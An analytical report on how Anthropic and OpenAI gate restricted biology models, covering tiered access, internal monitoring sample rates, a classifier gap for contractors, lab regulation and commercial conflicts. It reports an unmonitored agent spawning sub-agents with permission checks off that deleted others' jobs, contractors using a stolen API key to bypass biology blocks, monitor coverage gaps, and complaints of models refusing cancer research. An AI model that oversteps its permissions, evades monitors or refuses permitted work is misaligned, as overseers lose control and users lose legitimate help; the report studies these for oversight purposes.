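| Applicant | Typical request | Likely route at Anthropic | Likely route at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctor | Should a patient with failing kidneys get a lower dose of an antibiotic? | Fable, without approval | A general-access model, without approval |
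| Antibody company | How could this antibody bind its target more tightly? | Mythos, with standard-use approval | Rosalind Discovery, or Rosalind Research for frontier work |
| University virology group | Why does this virus escape the current vaccine? | Mythos, with high-risk approval for the project | Rosalind Research, or possibly Rosalind Biodefense |

A doctor can simply ask Fable clinical questions, because Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards on clinical tasks in August. Fable would probably pass research questions to Opus 5, for example if the doctor were planning laboratory experiments to find out why bacteria on one ward resist treatment.

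The doctor would need the hospital to apply for Mythos. The hospital's lawyers might object to the 30-day storage, because a doctor's questions can contain patient details. For a small study, accepting the answers from Opus 5 may be easier. If the hospital wanted a specialized model, Rosalind Discovery would suit such everyday work better than Rosalind Research.

**The antibody company** needs approval from the start, because Fable passes molecular design to Opus. It should also be the easiest of the three to vet, because it is a registered business with published scientists and a product that reviewers can understand. Its main worry would be confidentiality, since Anthropic would hold its unpatented designs for 30 days at a time.

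The company would still have duties after approval. If a scientist left for a competitor and kept a working login, Anthropic might not find out until the yearly renewal. The company might also need a high-risk approval for a new project, such as making antibodies against Nipah, while the rest of its work continued under standard use. At OpenAI, a similar change could require a further review to move from Discovery to Research.

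**The virology group** has the strongest need for looser safeguards and would be the hardest to approve. Its university can show that a biosafety committee has reviewed the work. But students join and leave the group every year, and some are probably foreign citizens, which could matter in a program that the US government helped design. If the group has three high-risk projects, it would need three approvals, each lasting six months, or six reviews a year.

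Reviewers might also approve only some of the group's work, such as a project on vaccine escape but not one on how the virus spreads between animals, even though the same people do both. A student on both projects would then have to use Mythos for one and Fable, with its fallback to Opus, for the other. Many of the student's questions would apply to both projects, and Anthropic would have to rely on monitoring to notice if the student used Mythos for both.

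## What limits apply to staff, contractors and the company's own laboratory

A protein designer who left the antibody company for a job at Anthropic would no longer need the approval that customers need. The limits on the designer's work would come from company policy, which Anthropic can change, and from laboratory law, which depends mostly on what biological materials the lab keeps and who pays for the research.

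Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* includes the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company's main rules on biological risk began as promises. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gave them some legal force. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. But the law lets each company decide most of its framework's content and doesn't specify which employees may ask a model about viruses.

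### Staff access to models without biology blocks

Anthropic has an internal-use setting that turns off blocking by its biology classifiers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed the setting because the company had mistakenly applied it to contractors as well. It is unclear which employees can use it, whether they must give a reason, and whether the laboratory's scientists always use it.

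Some staff work without blocks because the models' abilities have to be measured. When Anthropic later searched the contractors' conversations for harmful biology, the search also flagged 757 high-risk transcripts from its own teams.

Less is known about OpenAI. Its staff can switch off the biology filters, as they did for SecureBio's tests, but it is unclear who may do so for everyday research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during a model's development only if the model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI has put its biology models one level lower, at High.

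### What Anthropic monitors inside the company

Anthropic monitors how its staff use Claude, but mainly to catch Claude misbehaving. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the company's description of the system, in which other Claude models read a sample of internal conversations after they end. The size of the sample depends mostly on whether the model was using tools, for example to run a program or change a file.

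| Type of internal use | Share that a monitor reads |
|---|---:|
| Answers with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5 percent |
| Prompts and answers from common coding agents, where an action might have a large effect | 25 percent |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2 percent |
| All traffic | 0.02 percent, not consistently |

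These rates cover most internal users. A second stage filters out false alarms, and people read about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

A biologist's chats with Claude about an experiment would mostly fall into the last row. If the biologist asked 100 questions on each of 250 working days, a monitor would read about five of the 25,000. It might read none, because Anthropic excludes some kinds of non-coding use from the monitoring. The company logs most of that traffic, so investigators could review it later if they had a reason to.

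Even the five questions would probably not raise an alarm. The monitors check for models that deceive users, weaken security, sabotage their tasks or avoid oversight. They also check for anything that contributes to eight specific dangers, such as a model copying itself out of the company or poisoning its successors' training data, but an employee seeking help with a pathogen is not among the eight.

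Anthropic therefore monitors approved outside biologists for biological misuse more closely than its documented system provides for inside the company. It is reasonable to trust staff more, since the company has interviewed them and sees them at work. But Anthropic also vets its approved customers, and it still monitors their stored conversations.

The monitoring has gaps even for its main purpose. An employee whose use of Claude was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored and had permission checks turned off. One of them deleted other people's jobs. Staff noticed the deletions and shut it down.

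Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its strongest models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The company is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These changes came after Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, so they do little to stop a person from deliberately misusing a model for biology.

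Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, including human ones. It plans to finish this by the time its models can automate much of AI research. It is unclear whether an experiment on a bacterial protein would count as critical AI development.

### Unreleased models and the 14-day wait

The August report disclosed Model 2, an unreleased model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that only Anthropic's staff will use. It is unclear whether Model 2 is the internal model that rewrote the biomolecular software in September.

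Anthropic now formally reviews a new model before staff begin using it widely. It first allowed limited use of Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model, because the final version was new.

Zvi welcomed the review but questioned the order, since the longer review should come before staff use if staff use poses the greatest danger. In biology, which use is more dangerous depends on the threat. A novice who wants a weapon is more likely to be among millions of customers than among Anthropic's employees, so a public release deserves the longer review. An expert insider, however, could use the model months before the public, or use one that is never released.

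In November Amodei announced that Anthropic will experiment with another limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models." Häggström (2026) quotes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers two weeks far too short to slow the race toward AI that improves itself.

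The promise doesn't mention biology, so it wouldn't stop an Anthropic scientist from planning an experiment with a new model on the day its training ended. It might still affect the laboratory's team, because the same team trains Claude in biology. Using the new model to write biology training problems for its successor would presumably count as improving a future model, but using it to interpret the structure of a vault particle would not.

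### Eleven months of contractor work without biology classifiers

AI companies pay many people to talk with their models and judge the answers, and they use the judgments in training. Anthropic finds these contractors through outside vendors. The classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the stronger biology safeguards, until April 2026.

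The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access with the filters off. They produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate answers from a fixed set.

This happened because the contractors' traffic was marked as internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the flagging of suspicious conversations. Anthropic still had the conversations, but none reached a reviewer.

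The contractors had not gone through Anthropic's own vetting either. The vendors had screened them, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors." CB-1 is its label for the danger from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that someone seeking such a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, such as a role in red-teaming, where people try to get harmful answers out of a model to test it.

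After finding the problem, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---:|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All |

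The readers found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations, though a handful were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, and it expects someone making a weapon to need help with many steps over weeks or months.

This is fairly good evidence that contractors were not openly using Claude to plan weapons on a large scale, but weaker evidence that no one was hiding such use. By Anthropic's account, a red-teaming job was a likely way for such a person to get access to the model, and dangerous questions would have looked like assigned work in that job. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If five of them had come from someone who meant harm, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two-thirds of the time. A person who described the work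 as ordinary research might not have been flagged.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed the users whom the company had exempted from its biology classifiers, but it missed about 50,000 contractors who had the same freedom without anyone at Anthropic having decided to give it to them. The listed users were up to 10,000 people at a major life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. Anthropic had recently tightened the process so that employees of large organizations needed individual exemptions.

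In that report Anthropic called the contribution of its models to catastrophic chemical and biological risk "very low but not negligible." In its August report it acknowledged that the assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface," and it revised its rating of the February risk to "low." Anthropic does not define either term numerically, so the size of the correction is hard to judge. In August it also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, but for an unrelated reason, the incidents in security tests.

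The company's admission that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" is more important than the change of label. Zvi agreed that this was the right worry. Nobody had checked that the classifiers were running everywhere, though they may have worked perfectly wherever they did run.

A second failure involved the same vendors. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview with no biology blocks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found no theft of model files or customer data. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic had not noticed it before the tip.

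### Laboratory rules and private money

Physical experiments fall under older rules written for universities, hospitals and drug companies. Most of these rules apply because of government funding, so several may not cover a company that pays for its own research.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it bind a privately funded company in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Equipment and practices for handling microbes safely | Not by themselves, though state worker-safety law relies on them for dangerous pathogens |
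| NIH Guidelines | Work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Only if the company has NIH support for such research, or a contract or local law requires it |
| Institutional biosafety committee | Review of experiments, often before they begin | Only where the NIH Guidelines apply |
| Select-agent rules | About 60 listed pathogens and toxins | Yes |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Orders for custom-made DNA | No general federal duty when the May 2025 order was signed, but many suppliers screen anyway |
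| May 2025 executive order | Federal funding and policy for risky biology | Not directly |

The four biosafety levels describe how to contain a microbe. Level 1 is for organisms that aren't known to make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*, and scientists can work with them on an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted entry and safety cabinets for work that might create splashes or droplets. Level 3 is for pathogens that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Level 4 is for viruses like Ebola, which scientists handle in full-body suits or sealed cabinets.

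Biosafety levels come from a manual by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is guidance, not regulation. California's worker-safety rules, however, bind private employers. They require a laboratory to have a biosafety officer and a written plan if its work could release into the air a pathogen that the manual puts at level 3 or above, or a new and unknown one. Another state rule covers human blood and many materials made from human tissue. Inspectors enforcing these rules check whether workers could be infected, not whether the experiment should be done at all.

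An institutional biosafety committee is supposed to review the experiment itself. The NIH Guidelines require the committee to have at least five members, including two from outside the institution. It must approve many experiments with altered microbes before they start, and a few kinds also need NIH approval.

If an institution receives NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA, the NIH Guidelines apply to all such research there, including privately funded work. So if Anthropic paid a university to alter a virus, the university's biosafety committee would normally have to review the project. Anthropic could do the same experiment in its own building without a committee, unless it had taken NIH money for research of this kind. Selling Claude to government agencies wouldn't trigger the requirement. Many biotech companies set up a committee voluntarily because investors,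 insurers or partners expect one. Some places require one. Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, applies the NIH Guidelines to private laboratories through a city ordinance.

The select-agent rules are much stricter and apply regardless of funding. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed pathogen, or more than a small amount of a listed toxin, must first register with the CDC or the US Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, government inspectors visit the laboratory, and certain experiments need separate permission. Having a listed pathogen without registering is a crime. The rules also cover DNA or RNA that could by itself produce a listed virus, so a company can't avoid them by making the virus from scratch.

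The select-agent rules are weak because they cover only what is on a list. Nipah virus is listed, but the single Nipah protein in Anthropic's binder tests, which can't infect anyone, is not. Chikungunya, the virus in the grant application that Anthropic blocked in May, isn't listed either. A private company in California that wanted to make chikungunya more harmful would need a biosafety plan to protect its workers, and a permit if it imported a sample, but it would not need select-agent approval for the experiment. A separate federal law makes it a crime to develop any biological agent for use as a weapon, but it depends on intent and usually matters only after someone becomes suspicious.

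DNA screening could catch some work that isn't on the list, since suppliers can look for other dangerous sequences. Under the federal framework issued in 2024, researchers with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. A privately funded laboratory could choose a supplier that didn't. It could also make short pieces of DNA itself on a benchtop machine. No supplier would then screen the sequence, though the machine's maker might have built in a check.

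### What the May 2025 order changed

President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 on biological research stopped federal funding in countries such as China and Iran for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. It also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until the government had a new policy. An institution that breaks the terms can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, a severe penalty for a university but one that doesn't affect a company without such funding.

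The order also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework for screening DNA purchases, and 180 days to produce a strategy for research done without federal money. The strategy was to cover ways to limit and track dangerous experiments and to extend DNA screening to private buyers. Where the government lacked the legal power to do this, officials were to propose legislation.

A president can attach conditions to grants, but an order to federal agencies doesn't by itself create a licensing system for private laboratories. For a company like Anthropic, the order was mainly a warning that rules might follow. By calling for proposed legislation, the president came close to admitting that existing law left a gap.

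### What is known about safety at Anthropic's laboratory

Anthropic says its laboratory operates only at biosafety levels 1 and 2 and has no human pathogens. These statements are consistent, since laboratories often use level 2 for human cells even when they have no human pathogens. The description also fits the two results announced so far, the enzymes and the vault particle. Geo News mentioned a job advertisement for an expert in "protein and nucleic acid characterization," which suggests similar work.

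If the description is accurate, the laboratory is an unlikely place for a dangerous outbreak to begin. Level 2 rooms aren't suitable for the pathogens of most concern, and most of the select-agent list would be off limits. The description is less informative about the risks from toxins, which aren't infectious, and from what the laboratory learns. A group that never handles a human pathogen can still learn how a protein might help a virus enter human cells.

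The least is known about oversight. The spokesperson who called human oversight essential did not say who provides it. It is unclear whether the laboratory has a biosafety committee, whether anyone from outside the company sits on it, and whether its members can stop a project that senior managers want. A company could answer these questions briefly without helping an attacker.

### When a model directs the robots

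If Claude began directing robots in the laboratory, as Anthropic reportedly wants, the gaps in model monitoring and in laboratory law would both affect the same work.

Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes AI agents that already operate microscopes, robotic arms and liquid-handling machines, several at once. The standard cuts the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes, according to Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026), and Anthropic expects it to allow "autonomous, round-the-clock experiments." It also works with other companies' models and open-source models, so a laboratory could use it with a model that has no biology classifier.

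According to noze's technical article *Model Hardware Standard*, the standard's safety limits are in a reference file that accompanies each instrument. Limits of this kind can keep a robotic arm from hitting something or a heater from getting too hot. But they give the machine no information about what is in the tube, and a robot moves a millionth of a liter of virus exactly as it moves the same amount of salt water.

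In the four trials that noze covers, the agent wrote a fixed script, which then ran without it. A person could therefore review the whole plan and step in before anything moves. But the script may list only volumes, positions and times, and a reviewer would also need to know what each container holds and why the experiment is worth doing. If Claude corrects errors during a run, as the standard allows, someone also has to decide which corrections are small enough to make without a new review. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) raised similar concerns about permissions and monitoring the day after the launch.

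Suppose scientists in a private Californian laboratory ask a model only for a faster-growing version of an animal virus, and nobody intends any harm. The model's answer includes a change that might let the virus infect people.

The biology classifier might flag the conversation if it were on, but staff may be working with it off. Anthropic's internal monitors might cover the conversation if the model was controlling equipment, since that involves tools. But they would be checking for deception or sabotage, and the model would be doing what its users had asked. The instrument's limits would not block any of the steps.

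The DNA supplier might recognize the sequence and refuse the order. That would stop the experiment if the laboratory needed the DNA, but not if it already had the virus and changed it by growing it repeatedly in human cells. If the virus were a select agent, the laboratory would by law have to register before keeping it, and might need permission for the experiment too. Otherwise, federal officials might not hear about the work.

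The company's own review is therefore the one most likely to stop this experiment. Someone has to read the plan before the robots start, understand that faster growth could come with the ability to infect a new host, and have the authority to stop the work. At a university with NIH funding, the biosafety committee would normally do this. At a private company, it might be a similar committee, a biosafety officer or the head of the laboratory, who would be judging their own project.

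At present, a scientist in Anthropic's laboratory can refuse to carry out an experiment. A laboratory that runs unattended overnight loses this check unless the company replaces it with a rule, such as requiring a named person to approve every new organism and every change meant to affect what an organism can infect.

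## How large the gap is and who bears its cost

The access gap between a protein designer at Anthropic and one at a small biotech company has three measures: any difference in ability between the internal and public models, the delay (which can be months) before the public gets the same ability, and the range of tasks that the company blocks for the public but not for its staff.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks. They are the same model, so the 0.7-point difference comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The difference is presumably small because few of the test's tasks trigger them. Nearly all of a protein designer's requests fall into a blocked category, so the same safeguards could keep that person from using most of Fable's abilities. Benchmark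 scores measure only ability, not how long Anthropic's staff had the model before its release.

### The protein-binder campaign

The best evidence on the gap in ability comes from the protein-binder campaign Anthropic published in August 2026. A general-access model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a restricted one, Claude Mythos Preview, did the same task, and outside laboratories measured the results.

For *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), Anthropic wrote a protocol of about 16,000 words on how to run a design campaign and gave Claude open-source design tools, a computing budget and 16 target proteins. Claude made every design decision and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed each one. One target clumped during testing, which left 15 targets and 1,320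 designs. Of those designs, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude had at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets.

Each model first worked on many targets at once in a single 48-hour session. Mythos Preview then worked on one target at a time, with 24 hours for each.

| Campaign | Targets counted | Designs that bound | Hit rate | Expected binders per 30 designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical campaign in the field | – | – | 10–15% | 3 to 4.5 |
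| Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 13 | 88 of 390 | 22.6% | 6.8 |
| Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 13 | 104 of 390 | 26.7% | 8.0 |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 15 | 158 of 450 | 35.1% | 10.5 |

The other 90 designs came from smaller Opus runs on two targets, and four of them bound.

In the direct comparison, the restricted model produced about one more binder per 30 designs than the public one. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about one time in five. The evidence is probably even weaker than that, because the calculation treats the designs as independent when many were variants of one another.

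Working on one target at a time made more difference than changing the model. The two formats used slightly different sets of targets, but on the 13 they shared, Mythos Preview's hit rate rose from 26.7 to 36.7 percent. The slower, single-target format also had 2.8 times the computing budget per target, so Shanehsazzadeh couldn't separate the effect of focus from that of budget. Opus might have gained as much, but Anthropic didn't run it in that format on most of the targets.

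Results on individual targets varied widely. TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, is the target of the arthritis drug Humira, and several expert groups had failed to design binders for it from scratch. Opus succeeded with 12 of 90 designs, though eight of the 12 were variants of a single design. All 60 designs from Mythos Preview failed. On another target, the inactive form of a protein that limits muscle growth, Mythos Preview succeeded with 14 of 30 designs and Opus with none. Each campaign ran only once, and Shanehsazzadeh doesn't attribute the TNFα result to the models.

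The comparison with the rest of the field is also rough. Anthropic took the usual rate of 10 to 15 percent from Proteinbase, a public database whose entries cover other targets and other designers. Claude's own rate ranged from 80 percent on one target to zero on another, so the choice of targets alone could change the average a lot. RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, allows a better comparison because Adaptyv had run an open competition on it. Claude got 28 binders from 90 designs, and the competitors got 9 from 245. When Adaptyv retested the winning entry alongside Claude's best design, Claude's bound more than ten times as tightly. But the reading list Anthropic gave Claude included the competition's results, which the competitors didn't have.

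Newer restricted models may have widened the gap. In Anthropic's later test on 12 targets, nearly half of Mythos 5.1's designs bound, equivalent to about 15 in 30. The targets differed from those in the earlier test, however. In August, Claude's binders for the Nipah virus protein were weaker than the best competition entries, while Mythos 5.1's were ten times stronger than those entries.

Public models have improved too. Opus 5.5, a general-access model, nearly matched Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's November binder-design test. But Anthropic ran the test without safeguards, so customers may not be able to use that ability.

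### Other comparisons of ability

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduced a test of 99 questions about real biological data. One requires identifying the gene that scientists switched off in a set of samples. Anthropic gave each question to up to five experts. Of the 99 questions, 76 were solved by at least one expert and the other 23 by none.

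Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* lists scores on those 23 hard questions, and the more restricted models didn't always score higher. Mythos Preview, the restricted model from April, scored 29.6 percent, the public Opus 4.8 scored 40.0 percent, and the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 46.1 percent. In June, the restricted model therefore led Opus by one or two questions. Its lead was far larger in cybersecurity, where Mythos 5 scored 78 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws and Opus 4.8 scored 40 percent. At least on these tests, a security researcher whose request fell back to Opus lost much more capability than a biologist did.

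Average scores also don't show how reliable a model is. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at every question. Of the hard questions that Opus 4.6 solved at all, it solved 44 percent only once or twice. On the questions that experts could solve, that share was 9 percent. A scientist who asks a hard question once may therefore get a wrong answer even though the model sometimes finds the right one. Two models with similar averages could differ a good deal in how often that happens.

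At OpenAI, the clearest comparison is between the restricted GPT-Rosalind 5.5 and the general-purpose GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-Rosalind 5.5 is GPT-5.5 with further training, so any difference in their scores mostly reflects that training. The scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026).

| Test | What it covers | GPT-Rosalind 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
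|---|---|---:|---:|
| MedChemBench | Turning molecules into useful drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| LabWorkBench | Predicting how changes to a protocol affect an experiment | 63.2% | 55.8% |

OpenAI advertises the GeneBench result as a 53.7 percent increase in performance per token. Most of that increase comes from GPT-Rosalind using 31 percent fewer tokens, so the model is cheaper to run but not much more accurate. The largest gain in accuracy was on laboratory protocols. Troubleshooting experiments is useful to any bench scientist and is also one of the skills biosecurity researchers worry about most.

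OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a safety document for GPT-Rosalind-6 alongside several for general-purpose GPT-6 models. It is unclear how far ahead of them GPT-Rosalind-6 is in biology. Customers of the lower tier, Rosalind Discovery, still get Rosalind 5.5, which OpenAI built on an older generation than its current public models. Some approved scientists may do better with a public model for work that depends more on general reasoning than on biological training.

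### How long the public waits

The delay is easiest to date for protein design with Anthropic's Mythos models.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model for protein design |
|---|---|
| By 7 April | Anthropic had Mythos Preview and published its system card, but did not release it to the public. |
| By 9 June | Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 to design drug candidates. |
| By 27 August | The first outside life scientists had joined Anthropic's access program. |
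| 15–18 September | Other biologists could apply. |
| Early December | The public still could not, because Fable sends molecular design to Opus. |

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported the June results, which included promising candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. From the day Anthropic announced them until it reported its first outside participants, 79 days passed. The true delay was longer, since staff must have done the work before June. Counting from the April system card instead gives 142 days, but Anthropic may not have been designing proteins with Mythos Preview that early. Approved biologists therefore waited at least eleven weeks. The public has waited about six months since June, and Anthropic hasn't set a date for opening Fable to this work.

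The wait looks much shorter if the public only needs a model of similar ability. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of weapons risk, dates the system card for Opus 4.8 to 28 May, 51 days after Mythos Preview's. Opus 4.8 came close to Mythos Preview at designing binders and beat it on the hard BioMysteryBench questions. For these tasks, the public waited about seven weeks for roughly the ability Anthropic had withheld in April.

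Eleven weeks is a small part of the decade or so that a drug often takes to reach patients, but the gap can matter more at the start of development, because patents generally go to whoever files first. A company that can design and test a molecule in the summer may file for a patent on it before a competitor gets access to the same model in the fall.

### When a drug developer approves other drug developers

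ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) described a "broad, rapid push" into the health-care market, made up of research software called Claude Science, grants for work on rare diseases, and an internal drug discovery program. Anthropic also decides which drug developers may use Mythos. It could therefore gain from rejecting a competitor, delaying its approval, or keeping the newest model to itself for longer.

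The sharpest conflict would arise if a small company wanted to use Mythos to improve a gene therapy for one of the childhood muscular dystrophies that Anthropic's own drug programs target. Many such therapies use the shell of a harmless virus, called AAV, to carry a gene into muscle cells. Anthropic has tested Claude on AAV shells and warned that the same ability "could enable the design of dangerous viruses" in the wrong hands. Its reviewers would have a real safety reason to put the company through the slower, high-risk process, but the delay would also help Anthropic's program. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether safety or commercial advantage had decided the matter, and the reviewers might not be sure either.

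There is no evidence that Anthropic has turned down an applicant for commercial reasons, and it has good reason not to. It sells Claude to much of the industry, partly through suppliers such as Veeva, whose software for life sciences companies runs on Claude, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*. Those sales are probably worth more than a head start on a few rare diseases. A large drug company could also switch to OpenAI if it felt mistreated. A startup with eight employees has much less leverage because losing its business would barely affect Anthropic's revenue.

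Late disclosure makes the conflict harder to manage. Anthropic confirmed its laboratory only in September, and it wouldn't tell TechCrunch how many months it had been open, as Bot Mutiny noted. Customers learned of the drug programs in June. A company that signed a contract in April or May decided how much of its research to put into Claude before either the laboratory or the drug programs had been announced.

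OpenAI has a weaker version of the same conflict, because it works with drug companies but hasn't announced drug programs like Anthropic's. It has a lot of discretion over who gets GPT-Rosalind. One requirement The Decoder listed at launch was legitimate research "with clear public benefit", and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a slightly better version of an existing drug meets it. OpenAI is also helping Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, use GPT-Rosalind across its research. If OpenAI turned down one of Novo Nordisk's competitors, that company would wonder whether the relationship had influenced the decision.

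### What customers' contracts protect

Anthropic's 2025 standard commercial terms give customers fairly good protection on paper. They bar Anthropic from training models on business customers' content, classify that content as confidential, and let Anthropic use it only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the contract. Someone at Anthropic who copied a customer's unpublished molecule into the company's own drug program would almost certainly put Anthropic in breach.

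Those terms are older than the drug programs and don't mention them, which leaves gaps. A customer would have trouble discovering a breach, because two groups working on the same target with the same tools can arrive at similar molecules independently. General knowledge is harder to protect than a molecule. For example, an employee who learns from support calls that three customers have given up on a target can't easily forget it when Anthropic is choosing its own targets.

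A company applying for Mythos also has to tell Anthropic what it plans to do and, for high-risk work, describe a particular project. A competitor would find that description valuable even without any of the company's conversations with Claude. It is unclear whether the 2025 terms cover what an applicant discloses before approval, or whether Anthropic keeps the people who review applications apart from those who run its drug programs. Anthropic could adopt the kind of barrier that investment banks and law firms have long used between teams.

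The 2025 terms also forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service. Anthropic almost certainly meant other AI systems. But now that it develops drugs, a careful lawyer at a biotech company would ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that the ban doesn't cover drugs.

Technical protection would be better than a contractual promise, because data that Anthropic never holds can't reach its drug programs. This is part of the appeal of the planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic says will give customers "complete privacy". Until that system is ready, Anthropic stores approved biologists' conversations itself, so the drug developers with the most to lose depend mainly on the contract for protection.

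### Complaints and costs to science

Scientists complained as soon as Fable 5 came out in June. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked how the model would likely answer a researcher: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you." Others were angrier that Anthropic had planned to switch some requests to a weaker model without telling the user. pharmaphorum, citing Wired, reported that the company had dropped that plan and would show users an alert instead.

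The August revision addressed complaints about everyday questions but not Neyshabur's, because cancer researchers still get Opus for professional work. The alert mattered because a scientist who doesn't know which model analyzed the data can't repeat the analysis or describe the method properly in a paper.

Restricting access to models also makes published results harder to reproduce. For the binder campaign, Anthropic released its prompts, the models of its designs and the binding measurements, and every design tool was open-source. Any well-equipped laboratory can make one of the proteins and check whether it binds. But measuring the gap depends on how often Mythos Preview succeeds, and a laboratory without access to the model can't check that. Since each campaign ran only once, even Anthropic doesn't know how much the hit rate would change on a second try.

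Money also limits access. Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 per target on computing in the one-at-a-time format, which it acknowledged was more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford. That figure doesn't include the laboratory tests or Claude's own usage, which had no limit. A university group with full permission to use Mythos might still be unable to repeat the campaign.

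Anthropic has reduced this cost for everyone by publishing faster versions of more than 30 of the open-source tools. If the average fourfold speedup applied to the whole campaign, the $10,000 would fall to about $2,500. Adaptyv Bio, which sells the laboratory work, thinks a curious person with a laptop could run a smaller project for a couple of thousand dollars, including that work.

Institutions outside the United States have waited longer for access than American ones. OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind only to business customers in the United States. It began expanding access to eligible organizations elsewhere, including Novo Nordisk, with the Rosalind 5.5 update about seven weeks later. Anthropic's program also began with American organizations. This delay is a particular problem for infectious disease research because many of the laboratories closest to outbreaks are in countries that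 get access last.

Academic scientists may also have to compete with the company that supplies their tools. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covers the company's dispute with a Copenhagen group over the enzymes it announced in September. Anthropic could put hundreds of agents on its search. If the Copenhagen group had asked Fable for help with the same research, its questions would have gone to a weaker model. That difference could decide who publishes first next time, though it doesn't settle who found these enzymes first.

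### How the companies answer

Anthropic answers the charge that it competes with its customers by saying it works on diseases other companies neglect. This reduces the number of direct rivals but doesn't remove the conflict, because the few companies that work on rare muscle diseases are small and need help the most. Anthropic could also apply what it learns about designing and delivering treatments to common diseases if it later changed its plans.

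Both companies also point to wider access. OpenAI has opened GPT-Rosalind to the rest of the world and now offers qualified organizations an OpenAI-managed workspace, so they no longer need a large enterprise contract. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) named 20 partner institutions and research groups in a program that gives scientists free use of Claude. A project can get up to $50,000 in credits, according to Anthropic's August announcement for scientists.

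These offers make research cheaper but don't change what the models will do. In the same August announcement, Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would "still be limited to our Opus-class models" for the time being. A laboratory that received $50,000 in credits could not spend any of it on protein design with Mythos. Anthropic's protein design competition with Adaptyv is more useful to small groups in one respect, because it pays for physical tests of more than 5,000 designs as well as offering up to $1 million in credits.

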